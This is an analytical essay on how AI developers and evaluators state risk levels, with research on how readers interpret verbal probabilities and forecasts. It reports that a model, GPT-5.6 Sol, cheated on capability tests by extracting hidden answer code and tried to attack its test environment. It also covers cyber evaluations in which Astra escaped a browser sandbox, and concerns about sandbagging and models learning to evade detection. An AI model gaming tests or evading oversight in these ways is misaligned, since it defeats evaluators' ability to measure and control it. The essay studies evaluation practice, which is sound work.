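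OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended its monitoring and expanded its testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The burden of proof was therefore on the claim that the model was not dangerous, as it is supposed to be in a safety case.

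Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it counts as "ruled out", so it could apply a strict standard to one model and a loose one to the next without changing the published wording. It could fix this by stating the threshold in advance, for example that it will treat a capability as possible unless at least nine of ten assessors put its probability below 2%.

Anthropic's Opus 5 card shows how much the unstated standard matters. Anthropic used to rely on a set of "rule-out" tests for AI research, because a model that failed them almost certainly could not speed up research much. Opus 5 passed the thresholds on all but two, and Anthropic accepted that the tests no longer show that a model is below its risk threshold. It still concluded that Opus 5 "does not cross" the risk threshold, mainly because its staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The other reason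 was that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress, according to internal measures that Anthropic publishes only in part. These reasons are relevant and may be good, but they are the company's judgements about its own work. An author with a stricter standard might have written "cannot rule out" on the same evidence.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

By September, OpenAI had much stronger evidence about Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can build attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new version of the test from 20 newer flaws. While attempting it, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system.

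This kind of evidence is easier to interpret than the 300 failures, because a single success shows that a model can do something. OpenAI still had to make a judgement, since the first condition requires attacks on "many" critical systems and the company described only a few. "We now believe" expresses that judgement fairly but doesn't indicate how confident OpenAI was.

The safety claim in the same post is less clear. OpenAI believes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Its supporting figures include a refusal rate of 91.5% on requests designed to get around the model's cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. But this rate is for one layer of protection, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how often a request would get past all the layers.

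Another test gave Astra opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Astra never tried, while Sol tried in 56% of tests when its normal safeguards were off. The text of the post doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit for Astra's true rate.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The measurement was difficult because Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on how METR counts attempts that involved cheating.

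| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not think any of the three ways to score attempts in which Sol cheated gives a robust measurement. Counting them as failures may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

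The interval of 5 to 40 hours around METR's standard figure accounts for the limited number of tasks but not for the choice of scoring method, and both of the other estimates lie outside it. If METR had published only the standard figure and its interval, readers would have thought the result was uncertain by a factor of eight. The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. At the rate the UN Panel reported, one doubling every four to seven months, that is 18 to 32 months of progress.

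A single figure would also have affected how people ranked the models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. With 270 hours, Sol would have appeared far ahead of Opus 4.6. Readers given only one figure would not have learned how much the result depended on cheating, which is itself a safety finding.

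The three estimates show how the result depends on the scoring method, and the right conclusion is that this test could not measure the model. They are not a probability interval, because METR doesn't say how likely each method is to be right. They aren't reliable bounds either, and their average of about 117 hours would be meaningless.

METR still said it did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, but it didn't say how confident it was. It based this conclusion about risk on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion is therefore better supported than the time horizon, though it depends partly on evidence from the company under review.

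METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems. METR would worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's report that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Opus 5 is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would have caught any sandbagging.

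### What outside reviewers think of the grades

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In 2025, both METR and an internal Anthropic team endorsed the "very low" risk grade but criticised parts of the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Opus 4.6 "generally clearly represented" but identified some places where more analysis would help.

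METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. Anthropic had argued in February that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, but METR did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". The risk could still be very low even if Anthropic's reasons were poor. In Barrett and colleagues' terms, the review lowers confidence in the argument (P_conf) without replacing the probability in the claim (P_c).

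*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says the automated research grade "stays at" low, but METR had described the February grade as very low. Anthropic may have revised the February text, since METR (2026) expected an updated version, or the commentary may be imprecise. If the grades had published probability bands, readers could at least tell whether the difference mattered.

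Another grade changed because a safeguard had not been working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months, until April 2026. According to the commentary, Anthropic retroactively raised its grade for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". The models had not changed, but the earlier grade was based on the assumption that the filters were running everywhere. Stating this assumption with the grade would have given reviewers a reason to check it.

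In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 of helping to develop new biological weapons. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on many automated biology tests, but Anthropic relied partly on a small, 24-hour protein design experiment. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one run of Opus 5 produced 17 and the other produced none and was idle for its last eight hours. Mowshowitz objects that a competent user would have stepped in. The objection is reasonable, because the threshold concerns what a well-resourced team could do with the model, not what the model does when left alone. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 "does not cross" the threshold but did not say how confident it was. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", which is a small improvement in wording.

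These reviews are not fully independent. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Published criticism therefore deserves more weight than published agreement, since a company has less reason to block a favourable review.

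### Undefined words or invented numbers

Critics can fairly say that claims worded in undefined terms can't be shown to be wrong. "Very low but not negligible" is consistent with a catastrophe happening or not happening. When Anthropic changed "very low" to "low", nobody could tell whether the earlier rating was a mistake, was reasonable given weaker evidence, or was still correct for the older models.

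Companies can reply that a number would be worse, because they have no data to calculate it from and readers would mistake it for a measurement. Anthropic publishes numbers where it has a method for producing them. For example, it scores Opus 5 at 162.1 on an index of general capability, with a 95% interval of 158.0 to 167.3, which it calculated by recomputing the index with random selections of tests. It has no comparable method for alignment risk.

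A number can also mislead readers who don't know what it refers to. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions or gain improper access in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, a rate that would still allow almost 1,000 attempts in ten million responses.

Stating a probability of catastrophe wouldn't make a developer much more accountable. A developer that claimed a yearly risk of 0.1% when the true risk was 1% would probably never be caught.

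The reply is a convincing argument against giving a single precise figure, but it doesn't justify leaving the words undefined. A company could publish a probability range for each grade and explain that the ranges express judgement. It would then have to use the grades consistently, and a board could compare each one with the risk it would accept. Companies could also make predictions that can soon be checked, such as how many serious incidents their monitoring will find in the next six months.

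Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports but now values them for how much they disclose (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic could use defined grades without disclosing less. With invented figures, its September verdict could have read: "We judge the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned actions over the next year to be below 2%. In July our limit was 0.5%. The behaviour we measured has not clearly worsened, but we have less trust in our tests." Anthropic might choose other figures, and METR could then say whether it would set the limit higher.

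## Experiments on how readers understand words, numbers and ranges

A company that publishes a probability range for each of its risk grades depends on readers to use those ranges. Psychologists have tested whether readers do this with the IPCC's likelihood terms and with similar terms used by US intelligence agencies. They usually show people sentences from real reports and ask what probability the authors had in mind. Many readers give a probability outside the official range, even when the sentence states that range.

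### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the intended probability, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

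One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions. The other two groups saw a range beside the likelihood term in each sentence, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one within it.

| Term | IPCC band | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence | Outside the band, no range | Outside the band, with range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
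| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% | 67% | 53% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% | 46% | 37% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% | 49% | 36% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% | 73% | 60% |

When the sentence gave no range, the typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Adding a range halved the median estimate for "very unlikely", but it was still well above the 10% limit that readers had just seen. Half of the readers who saw ranges put at least two of the terms in the wrong order, compared with 64% of those who did not.

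Readers' mistakes tended towards 50%. Careless answers can cause this when results are averaged. If four-fifths of readers answer 95% and the rest move the slider at random, the average is about 86%, even though most readers understood the term. Medians are harder to shift, so a careless minority can't explain the median answer of 33% for "very unlikely".

The wording of the sentences might explain some of it. To get enough low-probability statements, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the IPCC's sentences, and three of the new versions contain a double negative, such as "unlikely" followed by "will not become more intense". They also averaged each reader's three answers for a term, so someone who answered 5% twice and then 90% after misreading a double negative would have an average of 33%. But they found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term, which counts against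 this explanation.

Describing an event vaguely can change how people read the probability. Readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways too, but the result is a reason to define an event before attaching a probability term to it. If an AI assessment calls an "advanced" cyberattack "unlikely", readers have to interpret both words.

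### The same test in 17 languages

A much larger survey had similar results. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Each person read eight IPCC sentences. One group had the IPCC's table of definitions, and the other saw the probability range in every sentence.

When readers had only the table, 16% of estimates for "very unlikely" and 19% for "very likely" fell inside the official bands. Putting the range in the sentence raised these figures to 32% and 37%. The gains for "unlikely" (37% to 43%) and "likely" (38% to 48%) were smaller. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of people took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

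In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Ranges also made people's interpretations of the terms more similar across languages, which would help a body such as the UN's AI panel, whose readers work in many languages.

Another remedy is to change the definitions. Budescu and other researchers asked people what the four terms meant in daily use, then used the American answers to set new bands. About 40% of estimates in the British and Australian samples fell inside the new bands, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. So fitting the bands to ordinary usage helped about as much as printing the official bands.

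This remedy suits climate reports better than AI safety claims. In ordinary usage, "very unlikely" covers probabilities well above 10%, so a scale based on that usage would be even coarser than the IPCC's for rare catastrophes.

### Intelligence terms

The IPCC's bands are hard for readers to match because they overlap and the outer ones are narrow. American intelligence agencies use the ICD 203 scale, which has seven separate bands, including 5–20% for "very unlikely" and 55–80% for "likely". In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested this scale on 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. Each person read eight statements from intelligence reports in one of four formats.

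| Format | Best estimates inside the official band | Average overlap with the band |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 59% | 32% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 64% | 39% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the term | 65% | 40% |
| Range in brackets after the term | 82% | 66% |

The last column shows how much the whole range a reader gave overlaps with the official one. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 percentage points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

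The table of definitions helped little, partly because only 47% of the people who had the link clicked on it. Those who clicked looked at the table for an average of two statements out of eight, and even their average overlap was only 44%. People in the multi-country survey opened the IPCC's table about one time in eight. A developer that defines "very low" in an appendix should therefore expect most readers never to see the definition.

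The higher scores don't show that people understand intelligence reports better than climate reports. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 15% is right on the American scale but wrong on the IPCC's. The volunteers had also signed up earlier to hear about a research project, so they were probably more interested than the average reader.

The subject of a statement may also affect how readers interpret these words. Wintle and colleagues found average estimates of 29% for "unlikely" and 73% for "likely". They compare these with an earlier American survey on IPCC sentences, where the averages were 44% and 54%, so readers barely distinguished between unlikely and likely events. The survey's researchers suggested several causes, including motivated reasoning, in which people interpret a statement to fit their existing beliefs. Readers of AI risk reports often have strong beliefs too, so some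 may interpret "unlikely" according to what they already think about the risk.

Printing both ends of a range can also help. In another experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, readers' estimates were less drawn towards 50% when they read "0–33%" instead of "less than 33%".

The psychologists Dhami and Mandel argue in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that assigning a numerical range to a word doesn't remove the word's imprecision. The Illinois and intelligence experiments show that "very unlikely (0–10%)" works better than "very unlikely", but not whether "0–10%" alone would work better still, because neither included a group that saw only numbers.

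### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Two phrases can convey about the same probability and still make readers think about different things. In eight experiments with 4,150 people, *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared negative phrases such as "unlikely", which the IPCC recommends, with positive ones such as "a small probability".

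In one experiment, 481 UK residents read either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility".

| Question | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that readers inferred | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why a flood would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought that a scientist who used the phrase disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Matched the phrase with a sea-level rise that no model had produced | 60% | 11% |

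"Unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability, yet it made almost everyone think of reasons why the flood wouldn't happen. The last result is also odd, because 86% of readers could correctly read the graph of model results. They seem to have used "unlikely" for outcomes beyond the evidence rather than for outcomes with some evidence behind them.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the topic. In an experiment with 414 people, Juanchich and colleagues put the phrases into newspaper headlines and asked how many of 100 climate scientists would agree. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effect was 1.17 for a headline about temperatures in Australia but only 0.21 for one about rainfall in Africa. The effects on the perceived strength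 of the evidence were 0.77 and 0.16, and the smaller one could easily be due to chance.

A further experiment with 802 people included a numerical range. All four groups read an IPCC projection about whether global warming would reach 3°C.

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers who focused on the event happening | Concern (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
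| "A small probability" of reaching 3°C | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching 3°C | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| "Likely" not to reach 3°C | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The range had much the same effect as "a small probability", so giving a range also avoids the problem with "unlikely". Rewording the claim as "likely not" didn't help. In a different experiment, readers saw more agreement behind a "likely" statement than behind an equivalent "unlikely" one, but that "likely" statement contained no "not".

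The results for perceived agreement may reflect people's beliefs about climate science more than the negative wording. Someone who believes that most scientists expect 3°C of warming will think that few would agree it is "unlikely". An experiment with 873 people partly supports this interpretation, because the effect was strongest for projections lower than people already expected and weak or absent for higher ones. Readers who expect AI to be harmless might therefore perceive much more agreement behind "harm is unlikely" than worried readers do.

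The shift in attention is better established, and it matters more for AI safety. A developer could write "It is unlikely that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon" or "There is a small probability that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon". If the flood result carries over, the first wording will make a board think of reasons why the model can't help, while the second will make it think of ways the model might help. A board deciding on safeguards needs to consider those ways. A developer that wants approval has a reason to choose the first wording, even if it doesn't do so deliberately.

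This could affect what people do. In the computer game used in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020), fewer players evacuated an area when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". This seems to conflict with the Illinois experiment, in which readers put "unlikely" events at about a third, because people who overestimate a risk ought to take too many precautions. But a person can give a high number when a researcher asks for one and still dismiss the danger when deciding what to do, which a survey that only collects numbers would not show.

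Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases such as "a low probability of severe drought". Such phrasing is an improvement for AI harms, but it isn't enough, because the readers they studied took "a small probability" to mean about 15%. A board that read this phrase about a one-in-10,000 risk could overestimate the risk by a factor of 1,500. "There is a probability of about one in 10,000 that..." would be clearer, because it gives the probability as a number and keeps attention on the harm.

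Readers also tend to link "unlikely" with extreme outcomes. If a developer writes in a system card that "serious misuse is unlikely", some readers may picture a national blackout when the developer meant the theft of a company's data. Those readers might then not prepare for the lesser harm at all. Naming the harm and its size would prevent this.

### Likelihood terms with a confidence grade

The IPCC and some AI developers also grade their confidence, which gives readers two judgements to interpret. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors, who should find this easiest. They contacted them in 2018, and 346 opened the survey, though many skipped questions. One task was to give a probability range for "likely" and "very unlikely", each with either high or medium confidence.

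| Statement | Official band for the likelihood term | Authors' ranges that fell entirely inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

This test is strict, because an author who took "likely" to mean 60–80% failed it even though the IPCC says that the boundaries are fuzzy. "Likely (medium confidence)" also has no clear official meaning, so the results for high confidence are more informative. Half or more of those ranges still went outside the band.

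When a statement carried medium confidence, the authors' ranges were about 3.4 percentage points wider on average, and both ends moved towards 50%. Many of them appear to have combined the two judgements into one vaguer probability. This is sensible for reaching a decision, but it defeats the purpose of keeping the scales separate. If experts do this with "very unlikely (medium confidence)", a board will probably do it too, and each member may widen the range by a different amount. The writer could avoid this by giving the wider range herself.

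Kause and colleagues think the wider ranges conflict with the proposal by Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, in which a wider range goes with higher confidence. The two may not conflict, because the IPCC authors may have widened their ranges so that they could have more confidence in them.

The survey also asked authors to choose a confidence grade for a finding after Kause and colleagues described the evidence and agreement behind it. Their grades depended somewhat more on the evidence than on the agreement. The IPCC tells authors that when both are low, they should report only those two ratings and give no confidence level. Just 12% declined to give one in that case. An AI panel that adopted the same rule would need reviewers to enforce it, especially for poorly understood risks such as loss of control.

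In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (2022), Irwin and Mandel point out that little research has examined how intelligence professionals interpret the grades of low, moderate and high confidence. A developer that borrowed these grades would be using terms whose meaning to their usual readers is uncertain.

### Whether ranges cost credibility or change decisions

Readers notice how wide a range is. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw a narrow range beside "very likely" gave their own ranges that were 11 percentage points wide, compared with 23 points for those who saw the full IPCC band. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest that authors print a narrower range when the evidence supports one. For example, "likely (80–90%)" gives a reader quite different information from "likely (66–85%)".

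However, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) found that climate scientists' wide prediction intervals seem less certain to readers than narrow ones, even though they may be more likely to be right. A prediction interval is a range for a quantity, such as a temperature rise, so the result may not apply equally to ranges of probability. If it does, honest developers are at a disadvantage. After the 300 failed attempts, a developer that ignored doubts about its tests could report a 0–0.66% chance of a successful attack, while one that allowed for them would report 0–10.6%. The second range is more likely to be right, but readers may think that the developer reporting it knows less. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by requiring every developer to allow for the same doubts.

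A forecaster's credibility also depends on whether the event happens. In two experiments reported in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that a forecaster who gave an event a low probability kept more credibility with a number if the event happened, and with words if it didn't. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

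This gives developers a reason to prefer words. If a company describes 20 harms that each have a 5% chance, about 19 won't happen, and in those cases "unlikely" will have served its reputation better than the number. The number will have served it better only in the remaining case. Words have other attractions for a writer. Dhami and Mandel note that they can express uncertainty in a face-saving way, and Collins and Mandel found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers did the reverse. Someone who reads that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" may therefore take it as advice to go ahead.

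Some evidence suggests that wording changes decisions. Besides the landslide game, Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of helping as one whose effect was "quite uncertain". Other people had assigned the two phrases the same probability.

There is less evidence on ranges, and it mainly suggests that they make a statement more credible. In the 3°C experiment, readers who saw "a 10–33% probability" expected about 20 more scientists out of 100 to agree than readers who saw "unlikely" did, but they were not reliably more concerned. In the experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" raised concern compared with "unlikely", but wording accounted for only 5–7% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. People might also respond differently if they had to decide whether to pay for a precaution.

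### From volunteers to safety boards

Nearly all the readers in these studies were members of the public, and nothing depended on their answers. A board member would presumably read more carefully, could ask the writers what they meant and might see the same scale many times. But the IPCC authors were experts on their own reports and still disagreed about the terms. Wintle and colleagues also cite research on weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases but vary as much as other people when the context changes. In their own experiment, people who were better with numbers stayed closer to the official bands, but the correlation was only 0.25, so skill with numbers accounted for about 6% of the variation.

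Higher stakes could make readers interpret probability terms more or less accurately. They give a board member a reason to look up the definition of "very low". But a board under pressure to approve a release has a motive to read "very low" as "negligible", and an undefined phrase makes that easy. Juanchich and colleagues say that researchers should test whether their results hold for climate scientists and policymakers. The results should also be tested on the people who approve AI models, who would be reading about less familiar harms.

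Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment in which AI officials and company reviewers read the same account of a model's test results, with one of four conclusions: that a successful attack is "very unlikely", that it is "very unlikely (0–10%)", that it has "a small probability (0–10%)", or that its probability is "0–10%". Each person would estimate the probability and then choose whether to release the model, knowing that release is worthwhile only if the probability is below 3%. Because the last three versions contain the same numbers, any difference between those groups' decisions would come from the words. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of adding the range.

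Finding enough participants would be harder. If 60% of people released the model after reading one version and 40% after reading another, researchers would need about 95 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing four versions would therefore require about 380 people. Few companies or regulators have that many people who approve frontier models, so several would have to take part.

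## What forecasting records show about the value of precise probabilities

A board can understand a stated probability and still be misled if the people who gave it can't tell a 5% risk from a 15% one. In that case, saying "unlikely" instead would lose no information, and the number would only look more informative. Researchers can check whether forecasters can make such distinctions if the forecasters have given many numerical probabilities and the outcomes are known.

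### Scoring a forecast and pricing a word

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 60% forecast that Syria's president will lose power, which scores 0.16 if he does and 0.36 if he doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A good forecaster can be unlucky on a single forecast, so researchers average the scores of many.

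The same formula can put a price on vague wording. Suppose that when a forecaster says 95%, the event happens 95% of the time. Her average score on those forecasts is

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

Now suppose she has to choose between "low", "medium" and "high", each covering a third of the scale. A reader who takes "high" to mean its midpoint, 83.3%, is working with a forecast that scores

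0.95 × 0.1667² + 0.05 × 0.8333² ≈ 0.0611

which is 29% worse. Rounding can also help. If only 80% of her 95% forecasts came true, "high" would score about 12% better than her own number, because it would correct some of her overconfidence.

### What rounding cost in a geopolitical tournament

Friedman and colleagues made this comparison with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The forecasts, made by 1,832 people between 2011 and 2015, answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its band and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

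| Forecasters | Seven official US intelligence bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

A few questions inflate the superforecasters' average losses, but their median losses of 1.7%, 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7% follow the same pattern. The best forecasters lose the most from rounding, and most of the loss comes from using only two or three bands. Ordinary forecasters lost less than 1% when their forecasts were rounded to the official seven-band scale.

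The two seven-band scales differ mainly at the ends, where the official bands each cover only about five percentage points, while the lowest equal band runs from 0 to 14%. The difference hardly matters for untrained people, but superforecasters lose several times as much accuracy when their forecasts are rounded to the equal bands as when they are rounded to the official ones. A scale for AI risks, whose probabilities are mostly near zero, should therefore have narrow bands at the bottom.

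However, precision near 0% and 100% improved accuracy only for some forecasters. When Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into equal bands and rounded the forecasts in the lowest and highest bands, superforecasters' scores became 32% worse at the median, but the median for all forecasters improved by 0.5%. An evaluation team that reports a 2% risk has usually never had its forecasts scored, so a board can't know whether the team is more like the superforecasters or forecasters in general.

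The ability to make fine distinctions between probabilities seems fairly easy to develop. Forecasters who had about an hour of training, or who worked in teams, could make finer distinctions than others. Education, numeracy and thinking style made little difference once the researchers accounted for accuracy.

The study probably understates the loss from using words, because nobody in the tournament wrote in words and the calculation assumes that readers interpret every band correctly, which experiments show they often don't. It probably overstates the loss from confidence grades. The researchers treated low, moderate and high confidence as three bands of probability, because analysts often use them that way, but the 11.8% loss doesn't apply to a confidence grade that appears beside a probability and describes the evidence.

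The Brier score is also a poor guide to the value of precision about catastrophes. If an event has a true probability of 0.01%, a forecaster who says 1% scores only about 0.0001 worse on average than one who gives the true figure. A board that used the 1% forecast to decide whether to accept the risk would overestimate the expected harm a hundredfold. A small loss in Brier score from rounding therefore doesn't show that a single band for all probabilities below 5% is good enough for safety claims.

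### Forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports

Tournament players are volunteers with no client to answer to. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each probability as one of nine values from 0/10 to 10/10, and outside experts later coded the outcomes.

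The analysts' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074. Someone who gave every event a probability equal to the overall share of events that happened would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. These results don't show that the analysts were better than the tournament players, because the two groups answered different questions, and some of the analysts' questions may have been easier.

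The analysts were mainly underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions. Events they rated at 7.5 out of 10 happened more than 75% of the time. Mandel and Barnes moved each forecast to a more extreme value on the same scale, for example from 7.5 to 9, which reduced the typical gap between forecast and frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. An organisation can make this correction only if it scores its forecasts, and Mandel and Irwin observe in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) that most intelligence organisations don't. A developer that describes its risk estimates as "conservative" might be underconfident, overconfident or neither.

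Vague forecasts were hard to score. Of 2,315 unconditional forecasts in the Canadian reports, about 16% used words such as "could" or "might" that were too imprecise to translate into numbers. A fifth of the rest described events so loosely that coders couldn't clearly say whether they had happened. When Mandel and Barnes assigned rough values to the excluded forecasts, the average score worsened only to between 0.09 and 0.10, so the exclusions don't explain the good result.

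When a report gives no numbers, researchers sometimes ask readers what probability it implies. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on one such study, notes that the readers' answers correlated strongly with their own forecasts, so they may have been giving their own views rather than the report's. Terms with fixed probability ranges avoid much of this problem. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and again found very good accuracy with some underconfidence.

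Together, the Canadian and tournament results support a scale with about seven to nine defined levels for this kind of question, but give little support to one with only "low" and "very low".

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasters have done less well on AI. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities participants had given to four AI results that occurred.

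| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

As a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' 2.3% has a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The four failures are not independent, though, since one mistaken belief about the pace of AI could have caused them all.

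Although participants underestimated some technologies, the experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount. Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat that rule.

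The Forecasting Research Institute has since regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked what the best AI score would be on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five where the 2026 forecast implied about two. That gap is less dramatic than four years of progress in a few weeks, but the forecast was still clearly too low.

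*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked for forecasts of METR's time horizon at the end of 2026, measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

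These medians look low even without that result. A figure of 1.5 hours on 20 April would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of the year at the UN Panel's slowest doubling time (seven months), and to about 6.4 hours at its fastest (four months). The expert median therefore matches the slow end of the trend.

### When a range is too narrow

Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's medians about half the time, so an outcome above the median isn't in itself an error. Judging the programming forecast requires knowing how much probability the experts gave to a score of 33% or more. The institute's summaries give only medians for the 2026 programming score and the 2026 time horizon, so they don't show whether the experts' own ranges covered either result.

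A range helps only if it is wide enough. If a safety report had given the 14% forecast as "10–20%", the outcome would still have been far outside those bounds, and a regulator might have trusted the range more than the single figure because a range appears to allow for error.

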